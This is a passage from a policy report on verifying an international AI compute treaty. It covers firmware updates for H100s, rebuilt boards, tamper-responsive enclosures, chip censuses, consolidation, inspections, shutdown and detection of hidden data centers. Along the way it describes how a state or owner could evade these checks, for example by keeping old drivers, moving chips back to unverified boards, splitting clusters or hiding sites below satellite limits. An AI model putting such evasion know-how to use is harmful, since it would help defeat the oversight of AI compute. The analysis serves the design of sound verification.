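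A reproducible build prevents NVIDIA from secretly switching files after the review, as long as inspectors keep checking the attestation reports. It cannot expose a flaw in the permanent code on the die, which checks everything loaded after it and cannot be replaced by an update.

### Requiring several signatures

The parties might prefer a chip that accepts new firmware only with signatures from both NVIDIA and a Chinese authority. There is no known way to make the permanent code that starts an H100's signature check require a second signature.

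Cryptography offers a partial substitute, in which several parties each hold a share of one signing key and can sign only when enough of them cooperate. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so an old chip could accept it if NVIDIA's signature method allows shared signing. But NVIDIA already has the complete key. It could divide the key among the parties and promise to delete the original, but nobody could prove that no copy remained.

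New firmware could add a second check later in the start-up process. The first part of the firmware would still need only NVIDIA's signature, but it could refuse to load later parts or to accept a license unless China had also signed them. NVIDIA could bypass this check by signing a replacement for the first part. Inspectors could detect the replacement through attestation, so on an old chip the extra signature would help expose cheating but could not prevent it.

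A new chip could have both parties' public keys in its permanent memory. For accelerators already in service, the parties could keep the firmware files in joint custody and seal the servers so that nobody could load another version undetected. That would protect the installation process without changing which firmware the chip accepts.

### An update that only reports

An update could have the chip report its identity, firmware and use without giving anyone the power to stop the chip. The existing signature check would accept it like any other update. The code would be simpler to review because it would not need to interrupt the chip's work.

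NVIDIA would probably find this easier to accept. It already sells monitoring as a way to find faults and idle chips, and has told customers that it cannot control the machines that run the software, according to TechRound. For a treaty, the reports would have to go to a joint authority, but Fleet Intelligence sends them to NVIDIA, so a Chinese company that used it would give an American company a continuous record of how busy its own data centers were.

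A signature cannot prove that an update only reports. The same key could approve firmware with a hidden shutdown command, so China would still want to review the code. Firmware that only reports would also be less useful to the United States, because a prover that openly broke the agreement could keep using every chip.

Reporting could be a first stage. Both sides could learn whether the code was reliable and whether the reported numbers matched those from taps and meters, then decide whether to add a pairing requirement. But adding it would require a second update, with a new signature and a new installation on every server, and either side could refuse at that point.

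### Smuggled chips

People in China who hold smuggled chips have no reason to install a restrictive update, since the chips already work. By the end of 2025, these chips had the combined computing power of roughly 660,000 H100s. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer, but Faisal reports that he acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing in December 2026.

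Installing the update could also expose whoever holds the chip. NVIDIA's online attestation service would receive a message signed with the chip's unique key. If NVIDIA matched that key to its sales records, American investigators could find the first buyer and begin tracing the people who moved the chip. Even if Beijing protected the holder from punishment, the holder might lose a supplier.

Local attestation would reduce this risk. A joint team could check the chips in China and give the United States only the total, although NVIDIA would still have to supply the reference values and a list of revoked certificates. China would have to admit that the chips were there, and the United States would have to let their owners keep them. NVIDIA might also need US permission to support illegally exported hardware. Members of Congress who have spent two years trying to stop the smuggling might see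 such an amnesty as a reward for it.

NVIDIA could try to reach undeclared chips by including the restriction in future drivers, since every H100 loads part of its firmware from the host's disk. Some owners would install a new driver to run newer software, but an owner who knew about the restriction could keep the old driver, and a smuggled H100 would continue to run as it does now.

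## Rebuilding boards and sealing servers

If a chipmaker refused to sign a pairing update, the parties to an agreement could still control the power to its chips. A rebuilt circuit board could route an accelerator's power through a verification module, which could then shut off the chip without new firmware. The owner could undo this by moving the chip back to an ordinary board, so the parties would also need a seal or enclosure to reveal or prevent the move.

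| Scale of the work | What it adds | Help needed from the chipmaker | Cooling | Repair and warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New module board, one chip | Module controls the chip's power and possibly its data | Contact layout and power sequence, unless engineers work them out; perhaps new firmware | New heat-sink mounting for about 700 W | Technicians can still swap the board; warranty almost certainly ends |
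| New baseboard, eight chips | Module controls power and PCIe for each chip | Connector layout and NVLink switch chips | Each chip keeps its own heat sink | Technicians can still swap single chips; warranty probably ends |
| Enclosure around a server or tray | Protection against tampering | Little or none | Must let out up to 10.2 kW | Most repairs break the seal |
| Enclosed rack or room | Protection against tampering for many servers | None | A rack needs its own air or liquid path; a room changes little | Repairs continue under supervision; warranty probably survives |

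### Moving a chip to a new board

An H100's die and memory share one package, which is soldered to the module board. A technician would heat the board until the solder melted, lift off the package, clean its contacts and solder it to a board that includes the verification module. The simplest design has a switch that cuts the chip's power when the module withholds approval. A more complex design also routes PCIe traffic through the module, which would have to handle 128 GB per second.

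Designers of the new board would need to know what each contact under the package does and the order in which the chip's supply voltages must be turned on. Makers usually keep this secret, but engineers could work out much of it by tracing the connections on an existing board. The designers could copy NVIDIA's signed firmware to the new board, but it might not start without certain parts of the original board, such as the separate security chip on some H100 boards. They would then have to reproduce those parts or ask NVIDIA for help.

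Factories in China already move graphics chips to new boards, although the documented cases involve gaming cards. TechPowerUp reports that they remove the main chip and memory from NVIDIA's RTX 4090, solder them to a Chinese-made board and add a cooler suited to servers. A later version doubles the card's memory to 48 GB. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes how a Russian technician did the 48 GB upgrade with a kit that costs about $142 in China, including the board and cooler. Twelve extra memory chips at $24 each bring the upgrade to $430. Including a card at its original price of $1,599, the total is $2,029. Finished cards sell for about $3,320.

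The technician also had to install leaked, modified firmware, because the card's firmware checks its identity against the chip's. Secure boot should block modified firmware on an H100.

Board designers can sometimes borrow from older products. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* examines a $4,400 card with a layout resembling NVIDIA's earlier RTX 3090. AleksandarK's *Chinese Vendors are Offering NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4080M and RTX 4090M* reports that Chinese companies also sell laptop chips on simpler desktop boards. More complex boards cost far more. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* covers a prototype that would need either an unusually complicated board or memory chips that no company has announced.

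In one respect, an H100 would be easier to move to a new board than an RTX 4090, because its memory is in the same package as the GPU chip. But the new board would also have to carry NVLink traffic, which an RTX 4090 board does not.

For the H100, the closest precedent is repair. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies fix NVIDIA accelerators in China, mostly H100s. One handles up to 500 chips a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 each. Another handles up to 200 and charges about 10 percent of the chip's original price. Their work includes repairing circuit boards and memory faults. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists cracked solder joints under the package among the likely faults. Some shops can therefore probably remove and resolder an H100, though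 a cracked die can't be repaired.

None of these reports gives the share of chips that the work destroys. That share is hard to infer from the trade's profits, because at the prices above, a factory could ruin 39 percent of its RTX 4090s and still break even on cards and parts. A treaty program could not accept such losses on H100s.

The repair shops are also far too small for the job. If all twelve matched the largest one, they could handle 6,000 chips a month and would need about 60 years to process the 4.3 million H100s and H200s. A program would have to build production lines, probably with machines that remove and solder the packages automatically. A cheating owner could also hire technicians with the same skills to move chips from verified boards back to unverified ones.

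### Replacing the baseboard

The eight H100 module boards in a server plug into the baseboard, so replacing the baseboard doesn't require soldering the accelerators. The new baseboard could have a separate power switch for each chip, which would let a verification module stop one accelerator while the other seven kept working. It could also route each chip's PCIe connection through a verification module.

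NVLink makes the baseboard difficult to rebuild. NVIDIA makes the board's NVLink switch chips, so an outside designer would have to buy them, salvage them from the old board or do without them. Without them, the accelerators could still exchange data over PCIe, at about a seventh of the speed. That would hamper large training runs, but it would also slow permitted work on any model that needs several chips.

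Moving accelerators to a new baseboard is slow, but it is much less likely to destroy a chip than soldering. Each accelerator also keeps its heat sink if the new board has the same dimensions. The owner could reverse the change just as easily by plugging the accelerators into an ordinary baseboard, so a new baseboard depends on its enclosure even more than a new module board does.

### Enclosures that record or react to tampering

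A tamper-evident enclosure makes it hard to open a device without leaving traces an inspector would notice. It can be as simple as numbered seals on a server's lid and a camera pointed at the rack. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use both. Some older seals have reportedly proved vulnerable, but a prover would find it hard to defeat thousands of them without leaving a trace on any. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to data-center accelerators would take engineers 2 to 10 person-years, and that a system could be ready for use in one to three years.

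A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion as it happens and reacts. One common design lines the housing with a mesh of fine conductors. A sensor continuously measures the mesh's resistance, which changes if a conductor is damaged. The sensor must keep working when the server has no power, so the enclosure needs a battery.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a battery-free design that uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), meaning small manufacturing differences that serve as a fingerprint. When the device starts, it measures the capacitance between conductors in the mesh and calculates a key from the results. That key decrypts the device's other secrets. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements give a different key and the secrets stay unreadable.

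Any such enclosure must tolerate changes in temperature and humidity but still react to a small hole. Petrie and Aarne add that calculating a key from a PUF may take seconds, so the device would also need sensors that react to an intrusion within milliseconds while it is running.

Erasing keys has a limited effect on a legacy chip. If the enclosure protects an external module, erasing the module's key stops it from signing reports, and the verifier learns that something has happened. But an H100 without paired firmware would keep working outside the enclosure, so the enclosure would have to damage the accelerator to prevent its use elsewhere.

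Petrie and Aarne suggest that charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip, which they consider suitable for retrofits because the die needs no changes. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes attempts to physically destroy the P100, an older NVIDIA accelerator. Some arrangements destroyed the chip, but others left it intact. A data center would need permits and safe containment for such a device.

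Destructive enclosures would make false alarms expensive. If a prover had 1,250 eight-chip servers and each enclosure had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per year, the prover would lose about 100 accelerators a year. At $20,000 each, that is $2 million, or $200 a year for every chip in the fleet. If the enclosures only recorded tampering, a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead.

### Letting the heat out

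An H100 in a server gives off about 700 W, mostly from a die of 814 square millimeters. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its heat sink, the heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across a layer of thickness *d*, area *A* and thermal conductivity *k* is

ΔT = P × d ÷ (k × A)

A plastic film has a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 W per meter per degree. If all 700 W of heat passed through a film 0.1 mm thick and the size of the die, the temperature difference across it would be about 430 °C, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducts heat 25 times as well would reduce the difference to 17 °C. A protective layer in the path of this heat would therefore have to be extremely thin or made of special materials.

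An enclosure that also contains the heat sink avoids this problem but has to let air through. At full power, the DGX H100 gives off 10.2 kW of heat, and its fans move about 0.52 cubic meters of air per second. Heating a cubic meter of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules.

10,200 ÷ (1,200 × 0.52) ≈ 16 °C

The air leaves the server about 16 °C warmer than it entered. If the enclosure halved the airflow, the difference would rise to about 33 °C, and the owner might have to run the chips more slowly. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with a metal foam that lets air pass but blocks any straight path for a tool.

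Radio waves could monitor a server's whole interior. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested this by sending radio signals through a closed metal box and measuring how they changed when someone inserted a metal needle through one of 416 holes in the lid. The holes were 2.5 mm wide, much smaller than the signals' wavelengths of 3 to 14 cm, so they barely affected the shielding. Small ventilation holes might also have little effect. A second test used a working server, where moving fans and changing temperatures could also disturb the signal. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes. The method is still at the research stage, and *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) continues the work.

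Liquid-cooled servers may be easier to enclose, because they need a few pipes instead of large air openings. Petrie and Aarne propose a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. This would suit newer chips such as the B200, which gives off up to 1,200 W of heat.

### Why larger enclosures are harder to service

An enclosure for a single chip has to fit that chip's board, connectors and heat sink exactly, while one around a server only has to fit the server's outer dimensions and let power, cables and cooling through. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, especially if they match a standard tray or rack. They regard an entire data center as the extreme case of a large enclosure.

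The drawback is that more parts can fail inside the enclosure. Technicians in China told BNN Bloomberg that an NVIDIA accelerator generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. The table shows how often someone would have to open an enclosure at those rates.

| Enclosure | Accelerators | Repairs a year, one per chip every five years | Repairs a year, one per chip every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
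| Single chip | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H100 server | 8 | 1.6 | 4 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 14 | 36 |
| Data hall | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

These rates may be too high for most data centers, because they come from people who repair heavily used chips that NVIDIA does not support. But even if the true rate were a tenth of the lower estimate, a sealed rack would need more than one repair a year. An owner could instead install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in an NVL72, where every chip connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU pods, where a failed chip disrupts the paths between its neighbors.

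A large enclosure also gives an intruder access to more chips at once. Sealing a room permanently is impractical, so guards and cameras have to watch people who enter for repairs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this approach, relying on access controls and inspection to ensure that devices are in the right place and wired correctly, without examining their silicon in detail. Cankaya and colleagues likewise treat the monitored facility as the boundary, and intend their gateway for sites with around 100,000 accelerators or more.

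Existing security standards show how to build such rooms. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models from theft, calls for shielded rack enclosures, rooms that block radio signals, and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another inside. Under that standard, the owner controls the room and excludes outsiders. A treaty would have to protect the equipment from the owner too, so both sides would need to control the doors and examine the construction.

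Shielding would also keep hidden transmitters from bypassing network taps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how to block such bypasses in an existing data center.

### Prototypes in 2026

Tamper-responsive servers already exist, but not for racks full of modern accelerators. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1, a server whose physical tamper protection is rated Level 4, the highest level in FIPS 140-2, the American standard for cryptographic equipment. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices had that rating, all made by IBM or by Private Machines, the SRX1's maker. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best current enclosures,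 but they cannot estimate the cost per device.

Several teams are working on enclosures for AI hardware. TamperSec, a start-up with staff in London and San Francisco, has advertised for engineers to design and prototype sensor layers and shielding. Another group, listed in PL Network's online directory, says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware and raised philanthropic funding. Neither has published test results for an enclosure around a working eight-chip H100 server. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an open task.

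A retrofit would depend heavily on this unfinished work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts an enclosure, which concentrates protection in one boundary, with the thousands of small circuits Petrie proposes for future chips. An H100 has no such circuits, so a flaw in the enclosure could expose everything inside it.

Rival states would also have to agree on who builds the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest nesting enclosures, with each side designing one. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since the side that doesn't own the chips has the strongest reason to make the enclosures hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing tamper protection may prove inadequate for a treaty, and that experts cannot check a physical design as rigorously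 as they can check software.

### What a rebuilt board would cost

The cost per chip of moving accelerators to new boards is

C = D ÷ N + B + L + t × v + p × V

D is the design cost, which is spread over N chips. B is the price of the board, and L is the cost of labor. Each chip is out of service for t days, and each day is worth v. The work destroys a share p of the chips, each worth V.

Suppose a design costs $20 million and is used for 100,000 chips, and each board costs $1,500 plus $200 in labor. Each chip is out of service for a week, which loses $2 an hour, and the process destroys 1 percent of the chips, which are worth $20,000 each.

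$200 + $1,500 + $200 + $336 + $200 = $2,436

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with high-level support. They state their goal in terms of the total cost of a data center. Colossus 1 cost about $46,500 per accelerator, so the $2,436 for a new board would be about 5 percent of that, roughly what they expect developers to accept under regulation. It would be 12 percent of the price of the chip alone, and by that measure the board would need strong political backing.

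Several inputs could be much higher. Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for a research program that includes more than a board. The Chinese repair shops' prices are the best available guide to the cost of skilled labor on an H100, though they include parts and profit. The DeepSeek figures used earlier imply that an accelerator serving a chatbot earns about $260 a day, over five times the $48 in the illustration. Nobody appears to have published the price of a third-party H100 board, so the table uses the $142 RTX 4090 kit as a lower extreme. Each row changes only one input.

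| Change to the illustration | Cost per chip | Share of a $20,000 chip | Share of facility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2,436 | 12% | 5% |
| Board costs $142 | $1,078 | 5% | 2% |
| Design costs $100 million | $3,236 | 16% | 7% |
| Only 10,000 chips share the design | $4,236 | 21% | 9% |
| Labor costs $1,400 | $3,636 | 18% | 8% |
| Labor costs $2,800 | $5,036 | 25% | 11% |
| A day of work is worth $260 | $3,920 | 20% | 8% |
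| The work destroys 10% of chips | $4,236 | 21% | 9% |

The board is the largest expense in the illustration, at 62 percent of the cost. A $1,500 board alone would add 7.5 percent to the price of the chip. Labor costs more than the board at the repair shops' higher prices, but a production line that repeats one task should be cheaper than a shop that diagnoses a different fault each time.

Several of these inputs could be high at once. For a chip that costs $28,500, the middle of Epoch AI's range for an H100 or H200, a $100 million design, $2,100 for labor and $260 for each lost day give

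$1,000 + $1,500 + $2,100 + $1,820 + $285 = $6,705

This is about 24 percent of the chip's price, or 14 percent of the facility's cost.

The share of chips destroyed is the least certain input. With the other values from the illustration, the cost exceeds 20 percent of the chip's price if the work destroys more than about 9 percent of chips. A trial before the program could resolve much of this uncertainty. If technicians moved 300 working chips without destroying any, the organizers could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. Losses would cost more for smuggled chips. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100, so each additional percentage point of chips destroyed would add about $450 to $530 per chip.

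The formula leaves out the warranty, which normally lasts three years. NVIDIA usually replaces a chip that proves defective in that period, but it told BNN Bloomberg that only the company and its authorized partners can provide the support customers need. If an accelerator needed repair once every five years at the Chinese shops' prices, three years without a warranty would cost its owner $840 to $1,680 on average. Restricted chips in China have no warranty coverage to lose, because NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace them there.

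Sealing a server without rebuilding its boards could cost much less. If ten person-years of design cost $3 million, spreading that over 100,000 chips would add $30 per chip. A budget of 1 percent of the facility's cost would provide about $3,700 for each eight-chip server, or about $3,500 after the design cost. A 5 percent budget would provide about $18,600 per server before the design cost. Two nested enclosures would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think that an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 percent would not make such a plan unworkable.

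## Inspection, consolidation, replacement and shutdown

Sealed servers and new firmware help only with accelerators that inspectors can find and whose owners let technicians in. For the rest, the parties to an agreement can use cruder measures, such as counting the chips, gathering them where inspectors can watch them, switching them off, buying them back or destroying them. These measures don't depend on a chip's internal design, so they work for an Ascend as well as an H100, and some could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centers can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready.

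### Counting the chips

Aarne and Petrie would start a chip census with chipmakers' records and any registries that governments already keep. They expect very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centers, and export controls already oblige them to keep records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Its census would also use the records of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Each state would collect the full records domestically, and foreign inspectors would check samples.

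The parties would then compare sales with declarations. If sales records list 100,000 H100s entering a country, owners declare 96,000, and scrap dealers' papers account for another 1,500, then 2,500 would remain unaccounted for.

100,000 − 96,000 − 1,500 = 2,500

If gathered in one place, the 2,500 missing chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, eight times the draft treaty's limit. But many of them may be in a landfill, and because nobody issued destruction certificates before the agreement, an honest owner may have no evidence that a failed chip went to a recycler.

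A census requires little from owners beyond paperwork, though it lets rivals learn how much computing power the owners have. It fails where the records end or are false. The first buyer may have resold the chips, smugglers leave no reliable invoices, and Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could press companies to falsify their books. Outside estimates of Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and the main records would come from Huawei. A verifier could compare Huawei's records with those of suppliers such as TSMC, which made some of the dies.

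Inspectors could test the resulting register without visiting every site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes asking owners to return particular chips at short notice. An owner that had secretly sold or moved those chips could not comply. If 300 randomly chosen chips all came back, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the register's entries were false. The test would not detect chips that were never registered.

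### Moving chips into monitored sites

The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building would be exempt, but adding a third would bring all three under the rules. A single NVL72 rack or CloudMatrix384 would also be covered. Owners would register each cluster's location, chip types, serial numbers and connections, and update the register every 90 days. They would also announce any move at least 14 days ahead so that inspectors could watch it.

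Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if inspectors can secure them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger monitored sites. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They would lose income during the move and have to pay for transport and rent. Owners that bought servers to keep sensitive data in their own buildings would also lose that protection.

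Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. The times in the table assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Less than 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours to 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 to 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days to 2 years |
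| Fewer than 16 | None | More than 2 years |

In every row below the top one, the deadline suits only the smallest cluster in the range, which would just about reach the limit as monitoring began. Larger clusters could exceed it, and one of just under 1,000 chips could perform about eight times the permitted computation before Day 100. The draft's main text also gives states 120 days to consolidate everything above 16 H100-equivalents, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

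Consolidation makes the other checks practical, though it doesn't show what the chips are computing. It could also speed up retrofits. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the parties already track them, while Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years.

A prover could evade consolidation by holding chips back or by splitting a cluster into groups too small for the rules to cover. The draft forbids such splitting, but inspectors would have to find the groups. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together over long distances.

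Gathering the chips also makes them easier for another country to disable. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it discourages cheating, but the state that owns the chips may see it as a military risk. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

### Cameras, seals and resident inspectors

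Once the chips are in known places, inspectors can count them, install cameras and seal the servers. This would show that the declared chips are still there and that nobody has opened the machines. Cameras cannot show whether the chips are running training or inference, so inspectors would still need power meters, taps or repeated workloads to check how they are used.

Staffing is expensive, though the equipment is cheap. American regulators place two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A treaty between rivals would probably need more, because each side would want its own person present at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts take about ten. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. At ten inspectors per site, covering all of them would take 3,350 to 13,250 people. Many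 of those sites contain few AI chips, but companies have built more large data centers since the estimate.

The main drawback for the owner is intrusion. Inspectors could see screens, layouts and customers' equipment, so the owner's staff would have to accompany them. Military and intelligence agencies might refuse foreign visitors altogether. The draft treaty would let their sites rely more on automated checks, though Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might consider this unfair.

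### Monitoring at existing missile factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added monitoring to factories that were already operating. It banned most American and Soviet missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For thirteen years, each side could inspect designated sites where the other had made these missiles. Inspectors could watch the perimeter and exits continuously, weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not go inside the vehicles or the factory.

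The arrangement could provide good evidence that no banned missile had left through a monitored gate, but it could not show what workers were doing indoors or whether another factory was making the missiles. The inspections had ended long before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations.

Gate checks would be less informative at a data center. An H100 on its module board fits in a backpack, so guards would have to search people as well as trucks. Operators can also send a trained model out over a network cable without anything passing through the gate. Inspectors at the perimeter could measure power, heat and network traffic, which give clues about the work inside but don't identify it.

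The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works inside the facilities it monitors. It covers more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Putting one seal on every eight-chip H100 or H200 server would take about 540,000 seals, more than twenty times as many as the IAEA uses.

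*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the IAEA combines these tools with accounts of declared material, satellite images and environmental samples. Samples can reveal nuclear work after it has ended because the work leaves particles behind, but computation leaves no such residue. Unless a tap, meter or log recorded a computation at the time, an inspector who arrives even a day later may learn nothing about it.

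### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot establish that a cluster is doing only permitted work, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch it off. Inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that it stays off. Checking that a cluster is off is the only check that rules out forbidden computation without anyone needing to understand the workload, and it works equally well on every make of chip.

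A shutdown is easiest to verify if technicians disconnect the main supply. A hall with 10,000 H100s can draw about 12.8 MW, and a meter built for that load might miss a single server. If only a 5 kW circuit for lights and cameras remains, it cannot run even one DGX H100 at full power. Inspectors would also have to check for generators and hidden cables, and seal the servers so that nobody could remove the chips.

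A long shutdown can cost the owner as much as losing the hardware. If each chip earns $2 an hour, shutting down 10,000 of them costs the owner $480,000 a day in lost income. If the chips are worth $20,000 each, the lost income exceeds their combined value of $200 million after about 14 months. At the $260 per chip per day implied by DeepSeek's figures, that takes 11 weeks. Customers also lose the services the chips provided.

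The weakness of a shutdown is that the owner can reverse it. A state that expelled the inspectors and reconnected the power could use those 10,000 chips to exceed 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Reaching 10²⁷, the limit in other proposals, would take more than three years, which would leave other states time to respond, but 100,000 chips would reach it in about four months.

### Trade-in and destruction

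A trade-in program would exchange legacy chips for new ones with built-in verification. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the same computing power would cost less. If each new chip matched 2.5 H100s, as current Blackwell chips roughly do, the program would need 1.6 million chips, which would cost $64 billion at $40,000 each.

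Manufacturers could supply that many replacements in a couple of months at 2026 production rates, but the replacements don't exist yet, and a redesign could take one to four years. By then, the H100s would be old and worth much less, and owners might want new chips anyway, so the exchange would be cheaper. But it would come too late to help in the first years of an agreement.

Payments could bring in chips from owners who would never install restrictive firmware. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. They think these programs could account for a large part of consolidation, especially for small clusters. A payment of $20,000 would not tempt the holder of a smuggled H100, which sells for more than $40,000 on the black market.

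If the owner can resell the old chips, a trade-in only moves unverified chips to another owner. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have supervised their destruction and issued a certificate. It also bans salvaging parts without permission. This is sensible because repair shops already return failed H100s to service.

Destroying a chip in front of inspectors permanently removes that particular chip. To prevent the owner from substituting other chips, inspectors could first have each H100 sign a message with its built-in key. A broken chip cannot sign, so they would have to identify it by serial number and physical examination. An owner might also hand over worn-out accelerators and keep the best ones. Destroying 10,000 working H100s would cost the owner about $200 million, minus any compensation.

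Scher and colleagues think that if states destroyed all existing chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a country that wanted to break the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they believe inspectors can track and monitor them and doubt the extra delay is worth losing every permitted use. The case for destruction is therefore stronger if monitoring proves unreliable or the parties doubt they could respond quickly to a state that restarts its chips.

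### Finding sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding existing chips outside the system. They expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable before the other two tasks as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

They reason that the other tasks have a fallback. If monitoring fails at a known site, the parties can cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, they can halt production at the few factories that can make them. Neither fallback helps with a cluster whose location is unknown. As hidden clusters get smaller, they also look more like ordinary buildings, and the parties have more buildings to check.

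Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. The main clue at that size is cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

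The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. The true limit for an undisguised building could therefore be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, newer chips do more work per watt. Counting only the chips' rated power, a 10 MW site full of B200s would hold the equivalent of nearly 15,000 H100s.

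Electricity records also become less useful as loads get smaller. A constant load of 10 MW is rare enough to investigate, though it may turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all aluminum smelters, in case a state has converted one into a data center. But a load of 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100s, is common among the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

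All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, though the largest would be hard to hide.

A site just too small for satellites to detect would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but little more than a day to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, few enough to cool with the type of chiller used in supermarkets.

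Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a chip remains traceable even if its owner spreads a cluster over many sites. If the parties can track all new chips, they only need to find the hidden chips that already existed when the agreement began.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A hidden data center needs people to build, supply and run it. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, and three of them depend on such people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence work. All three can address both hidden sites and false declarations without new hardware.

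Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs in which employees could confidentially read parts of their employer's declarations, so that they would know if those parts were false. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a state to silence them. The programs could also offer anonymity and rewards. In interviews, inspectors would instead look for contradictions among people who may be trying to keep a secret. Both the programs and the interviews would need agreed limits on questions to protect trade secrets.

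The number of people who know is important. If each has an independent chance *p* of revealing the project in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year, a project known to 20 people has an 18 percent chance of exposure in that year, and one known to 100 people has a 63 percent chance. For comparison, Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 to Meta's Llama 3 and 712 to Google's Gemini, not including construction and maintenance staff.

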